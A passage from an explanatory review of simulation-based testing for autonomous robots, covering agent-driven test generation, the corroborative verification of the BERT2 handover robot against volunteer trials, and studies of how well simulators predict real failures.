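Eder and Pipe took part in a later project that let the agents react during the simulation. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2019), in *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, programmed pedestrians in Jason and placed them beside a 99-metre road. A vehicle drove along it at 9 metres per second. A test succeeded if a pedestrian stepped in front of the vehicle while there was still enough distance for it to avoid a collision. The team ran each behaviour 1,000 times for every number of pedestrians they tried. With three pedestrians, the results were:

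| Pedestrian behaviour | Lines of code | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Move at random | 23 | 42.7% |
| Walk along the pavement, cross at a random time | 82 | 56.0% |
| Walk along the pavement, cross when the vehicle is near | 86 | 85.5% |
| As above, but only the nearest pedestrian crosses | 235 | 71.7% |

Timing the crossing by the vehicle's position took four more lines of code than choosing a random time, and raised the success rate by almost 30 percentage points. The advantage shrank with more pedestrians, because the situation arises anyway on a crowded road. The agents that tracked the vehicle also used four to five times as much computing time on their actions.

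The vehicle in this experiment never braked or turned, and Chance and colleagues did not consider whether it passed or failed. Their results show that reactive agents can create a dangerous situation more often, but not that these agents find more faults in a vehicle's software.

Two years later, Eder and two colleagues from the University of Bremen proposed a different role for agents. In *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021) suggested running many tests at once, some in the cloud and some on the real vehicle, train or aircraft. A coordinating agent would track which transitions of the software the tests had exercised and use this coverage to direct other agents towards the missing ones while the tests were running. They worked through a freight-train controller example but reported no experiment with the agents, and they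 left human-robot collaboration to future work.

### Human behaviour from a language model

Newer projects often use language models to simulate people. *From Ideal to Real* (2026), a paper on safety testing for smart homes, describes a move from simple scripted agents to agents based on language models. In *PACT* (2026), a study of when a household robot should ask its user a question, Llama-3.1-8B generates intentions and tasks for ten simulated people, hour by hour. It bases them on each person's profile, the time, the surroundings and what the person did earlier.

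*Vision Language Model-Based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is a closer successor to the Bristol work, by researchers in Norway and Spain and at PAL Robotics, which makes TIAGo. The method gives GPT-4.1 a labelled map of a simulated warehouse, the robot's route and a requirement that the test should make the robot break. The model describes a scene, gives two simulated people tasks and plots their paths, then checks its plan for mistakes. A separate program moves the people through the simulation and lets them react to the robot. The language model then uses the results to adjust the people's behaviour so that the robot breaks the requirement more severely.

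Wu and colleagues compared this system with a version that had no feedback or memory of earlier scenarios. With feedback, the robot's average distance from the nearest object fell on all five routes, and on one route collisions with people rose from 0.7 to 8 per scenario. Feedback affected efficiency much less, lengthening journeys by about 2% to 7%.

Feedback and memory made the written descriptions of the scenarios more diverse in all 15 combinations of route and requirement, but made the simulated movements of the robot and people more diverse in only seven, none of them in the collision tests. The feedback measured how badly the robot had broken a requirement. Wu and colleagues did not measure code coverage, so their system would not reveal code that no test had reached.

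The language model removes the need to write plans for the simulated person, but people still have to check its output. The team reviewed the model's descriptions of the warehouse by hand, and their industrial partners recommended that an expert also confirm that the scenarios are feasible. With a BDI agent, an engineer can trace each action back to the belief and goal that triggered it.

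## Checking the simulated results against the real robot

All the handover tests described so far ran in a simulator. To find out how well such results match the behaviour of the physical BERT2, the Bristol team worked with Matt Webster, Clare Dixon and Michael Fisher at the University of Liverpool. Their method, corroborative verification and validation, applies model checking, simulation and physical trials to the same requirement. Verification means checking whether a system meets its written requirements, and validation means checking whether it does its job in real use. If the results differ, the engineers look for a mistake in a model, a tool or the way they expressed the requirement, then correct it and check again.

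Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) first described the method in *An Assurance-based Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, and published a revised version under the present name in 2019. They applied it mainly to the percentage of handovers that succeed, because models can differ in ways that a yes-or-no result would not show. They set targets of 95% for a hypothetical factory and 60% for a research prototype.

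### From 100% to 88%

The team began with PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Their model had about 300 lines and covered what they called the typical use case, in which the person knows the task and wants it to succeed. The modelled person's gaze, pressure and location were therefore always correct. The team had no measurements of BERT2's sensors, so they guessed that each would recognise correct behaviour 95% of the time. PRISM calculated a success rate of 99.9995%.

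In simulation, only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded, mainly because the object slipped from the robot's hand. The team had noticed the slipping while watching early runs. Their original monitor started only when all three sensor readings were good, so it could miss an object that had already fallen. They rewrote it to start at the grasp and keep checking that the object was still in the hand. The PRISM model did not include slipping.

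To see which was more accurate, the team had the real robot grasp and carry the object 100 times. The object slipped three times, less often than in the simulation. Because both methods gave a success rate above 60%, the team decided that trials with people were worth the cost.

Ten volunteers practised until they had completed three handovers in a row, then did ten each. They completed 88 of the 100. In the other 12, the object slipped twice, the pressure sensing missed a gentle pull seven times, and the motion-tracking system lost the object three times, so the person's hand no longer seemed to be on it.

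The team then tuned the simulator. They replaced the default weights, materials and joint limits with more realistic values, and made the tracking system misplace the object in 3.1% of readings. To approximate the failure rate in the trials, they also lowered the weakest simulated pull by trial and error from 5 newtons to 1. The table compares the trials with 500 runs of the tuned simulator.

| Result | Volunteer trials | Tuned simulator |
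|---|---|---|
| Successful handover | 88 of 100 (88.0%) | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
| Object slipped | 2 of 100 (2.0%) | 8 of 499 (1.6%) |
| Correct gaze missed | 0 of 98 | 0 of 491 |
| Correct pressure missed | 7 of 98 (7.1%) | 32 of 491 (6.5%) |
| Correct location missed | 3 of 98 (3.1%) | 21 of 491 (4.3%) |
| Control code crashed | 0 of 100 | 1 of 500 (0.2%) |

Finally, the team corrected the PRISM model. In the original, the robot kept reading its sensors until all three readings were good or 100 seconds had passed. A sensor that wrongly rejected a ready person could be read again many times, so almost every handover eventually succeeded. In the trials, BERT2 based its decision on a single set of readings. The repeated readings were a bigger mistake than the guessed reliabilities, which would have given a success rate of 0.95³, or about 86%, with one reading per sensor.

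The team limited each sensor to one reading and put in the failure rates from the trials, which gave 90.0%. Adding the 2% chance of a slip reduced this to 88.2%, and adding the 0.2% chance of a crash reduced it to 88.0%. The calculation is short enough to do by hand:

0.9286 (pressure) × 0.9694 (location) × 0.98 (grip) × 0.998 (no crash) = 0.880

Webster and colleagues concluded that BERT2 met the 60% target but missed the 95% target. They recommended making its sensing less sensitive to momentary errors. The mistaken PRISM model suggests how much repeated readings could help, but only if the errors are random. They may not be, because someone who pulls too gently may keep doing so.

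### How much the agreement is worth

The three final figures lie within 0.2 percentage points of one another, but they are not independent. Three of the four numbers in the PRISM calculation come from the volunteer trials, and the fourth from one crash in the simulator. Multiplying the trials' failure rates was bound to give a result close to their success rate. The simulator had also been tuned to reproduce the failures seen in the trials, so its agreement mainly shows that the tuning worked. An independent check would have needed new trials not used in the tuning, perhaps with different people or another object.

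Webster and colleagues concede that the match in overall success "slightly overestimates the true accuracy of the simulator", because the rates of individual failures matched less well. The simulator produced too few slips and too many location errors, which partly cancelled out. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, likewise describes the difference between simulation and reality as many smaller gaps. Still, Webster and colleagues argue that agreement between the methods gives more confidence than the trials alone.

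The team reports the average of the three results as 87.9% ± 0.1%. That range reflects only how close the results are to one another, and the uncertainty from having just 100 trials is much larger. The Agresti–Coull method, which the team suggested for future work, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%. Both targets fall outside this interval, which supports the team's conclusion if the 100 handovers were independent.

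The trials may not have been independent, because each volunteer did ten. Two people accounted for seven of the 12 failures, while four people had none. Treating each person's score as a single observation gives a rough interval of 78% to 98%. The robot still clearly meets the 60% target, but the evidence that it would miss 95% with other people is weaker.

The volunteers were also unusually familiar with robotics. They included three postgraduate robotics students, four postdoctoral roboticists and a robotics entrepreneur. The team found no significant effect of experience, but with only two people new to robotics, their test could easily have missed one. An operator relayed the volunteers' spoken signals by pressing a key, so the success rate does not include speech recognition failures.

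Sometimes the methods still disagree after several rounds of correction, because the team runs out of time or a model cannot include enough detail. Webster and colleagues suggest that engineers can then use the lowest estimate as a minimum. If three methods put reliability at 92%, 93% and 98%, all of them support a claim of at least 92%. This works only if the lowest estimate is not too high. For example, if three models all left out slipping, all their estimates could be higher than the real robot's reliability.

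### Faults and gaps that one method revealed

The crash appeared only in simulation. The motion planner did not respond in time, and BERT2's control code had no way to handle the error. The crash caused the only breaches of two rules, that the robot must decide in time and that every handover must end in a release, a refusal or a timeout. A fault that occurs once in 500 runs has about an 18% chance of appearing in 100 trials. Each simulation took about 69 seconds, so a laptop could run all 500 in less than ten hours.

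In the trials, people came within 10 centimetres of the robot, which never happened in the 500 simulations. The monitor for the robot's hand speed near a person therefore recorded no verdicts in simulation, but 90 passes in the trials. In the team's earlier simulations, the robot had broken this speed rule in every run that checked it. Something in the robot, the simulator, the tests or the monitor must have differed between the two studies.

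Simulation detected the starting-speed fault in 13% of runs, and trials on the real robot detected it in 20%. The paper's text reports 78 failures in the 98 trials, but its table shows 78 passes. PRISM could not check this requirement or the two on closeness to people, because the model contained no speeds or distances.

Comparing the methods also exposed a badly written monitor. One requirement is that BERT2 hands over the object if the person is ready. In the trials, the team judged readiness by watching the person, and found ten failures in 98 handovers. In simulation, the monitor checked for good sensor readings instead, and reported no failures in 446. It could not detect cases where a sensor error made the robot withhold the object from a person who was ready.

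The same definition affected the opposite requirement, that BERT2 keeps the object if the person is not ready. The simulator recorded 53 passes, but in all of those runs the simulated person was ready and there was a sensor error. In the trials, the volunteers were always ready. PRISM gave the requirement a probability of 1, but the modelled person always behaved correctly. None of the three methods tested BERT2 with a person who was not ready, and the trials could not show how often the sensors would misclassify a distracted person as attentive.

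The later paper *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (2022) proposes finding such gaps by running simulations at the boundaries of the assumptions behind a formal proof. For BERT2, these simulations would include people who look away or let go of the object.

### How well simulations predict real failures

Eder and other Bristol researchers later used the method on a group of robots that fetch items in a cloakroom. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) simulated five robots that had to stay out of a zone in front of a fire exit, then ran the same task with physical robots. External cameras tracked the robots' positions, whereas the BERT2 team had relied on the robot's own sensing to measure speeds and distances.

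| Average time in a 200-second run | Simulation (10 runs) | Physical robots (5 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the fire-exit zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot in the surrounding buffer zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
| One robot in the buffer zone | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

The simulation correctly showed that the robots would block the exit, but it underestimated how long they would block it. Five physical runs are too few to measure the difference precisely, especially because the robots move partly at random.

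Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, measured how often a simulator missed real failures. They added patches of noise to the camera images that a neural network uses to steer a small rover, and checked whether the rover left its track. They ran each of 60 noise patterns twice in the Gazebo simulator and compared the 120 results with those of the physical rover.

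| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on it | 28 | 31 |

When the simulated rover failed, the real one nearly always did too. But the simulator missed 28 of the 86 real failures. The real track had tighter turns than the simulated one, which may explain some of the misses. Because the noise made the real rover fail in 72% of the comparisons, even a poor simulator would often have predicted a failure correctly.

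A simulator can still help to estimate a real success rate without matching reality closely. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, recreate each physical trial in simulation and measure how far the two results differ. They use the average difference to correct the results of many more simulations:

estimated real success = average simulated success + average of (real − simulated) in the paired trials

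If the simulations succeed 70% of the time, and the real robot does 5 percentage points better in the paired trials, the estimated success rate for the real robot is 75%. The method also gives a valid confidence interval. In experiments with robots that handle objects, it needed 20% to 25% fewer physical trials to reach similar precision. However, the method may save no trials if the simulator predicts individual results badly.

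The BERT2 team could not easily have done this with their recordings, because they could not recover how hard each volunteer had pulled on the object.

### Simulation-based testing at a robot company

Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, studied how this kind of testing works at ANYbotics, a Zurich company that makes ANYmal, a four-legged robot for inspecting industrial sites. They adapted Surrealist, a tool built for drones, which moves and resizes simulated obstacles to bring the robot closer to a collision. Connecting it to ANYmal took three months but only about 600 lines of new code in the testing tools.

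In a pilot, Surrealist generated 429 tests against an experimental navigation program, which completed 40.3% of them. A second program completed 71.2% of the same tests. The comparison slightly favours the second program because Surrealist had searched for the first one's weaknesses, but the second still completed 68.3% of a new set aimed at its own weaknesses. All these tests were deliberately difficult, so the percentages do not estimate how often the robot would succeed at work.

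ANYbotics then used the tool for six months on its current navigation software and four candidates for the next release. The detailed results are confidential, so the public evidence is a survey of eight engineers, three of whom had used the tool. All eight rated it effective or very effective at finding previously unknown failures. None had more than marginal concerns about the difference between simulation and reality.

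Khatiri and colleagues conclude that this difference is a "relative, not absolute" barrier. It was manageable for obstacle avoidance because the company had an accurate model of the robot and its software simplified the sensor data before planning a path. It mattered more for perception because the simulator lacked realistic sensor noise and the irregular shapes of real industrial equipment. They do not report how many simulated failures also occurred on the real robot.

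The engineers did not treat simulation as a replacement for physical tests. One said they would not release new navigation software without testing it in Surrealist, while another still wanted further real-world validation. Most found the tool very valuable for deciding which physical tests to run first. Field tests of the current software revealed two new types of failure, which the researchers used to build more simulated tests. Three of the eight engineers said turning a real failure into a simulated scene took a lot of effort, and wanted software to build the scene from the robot's sensor recordings.
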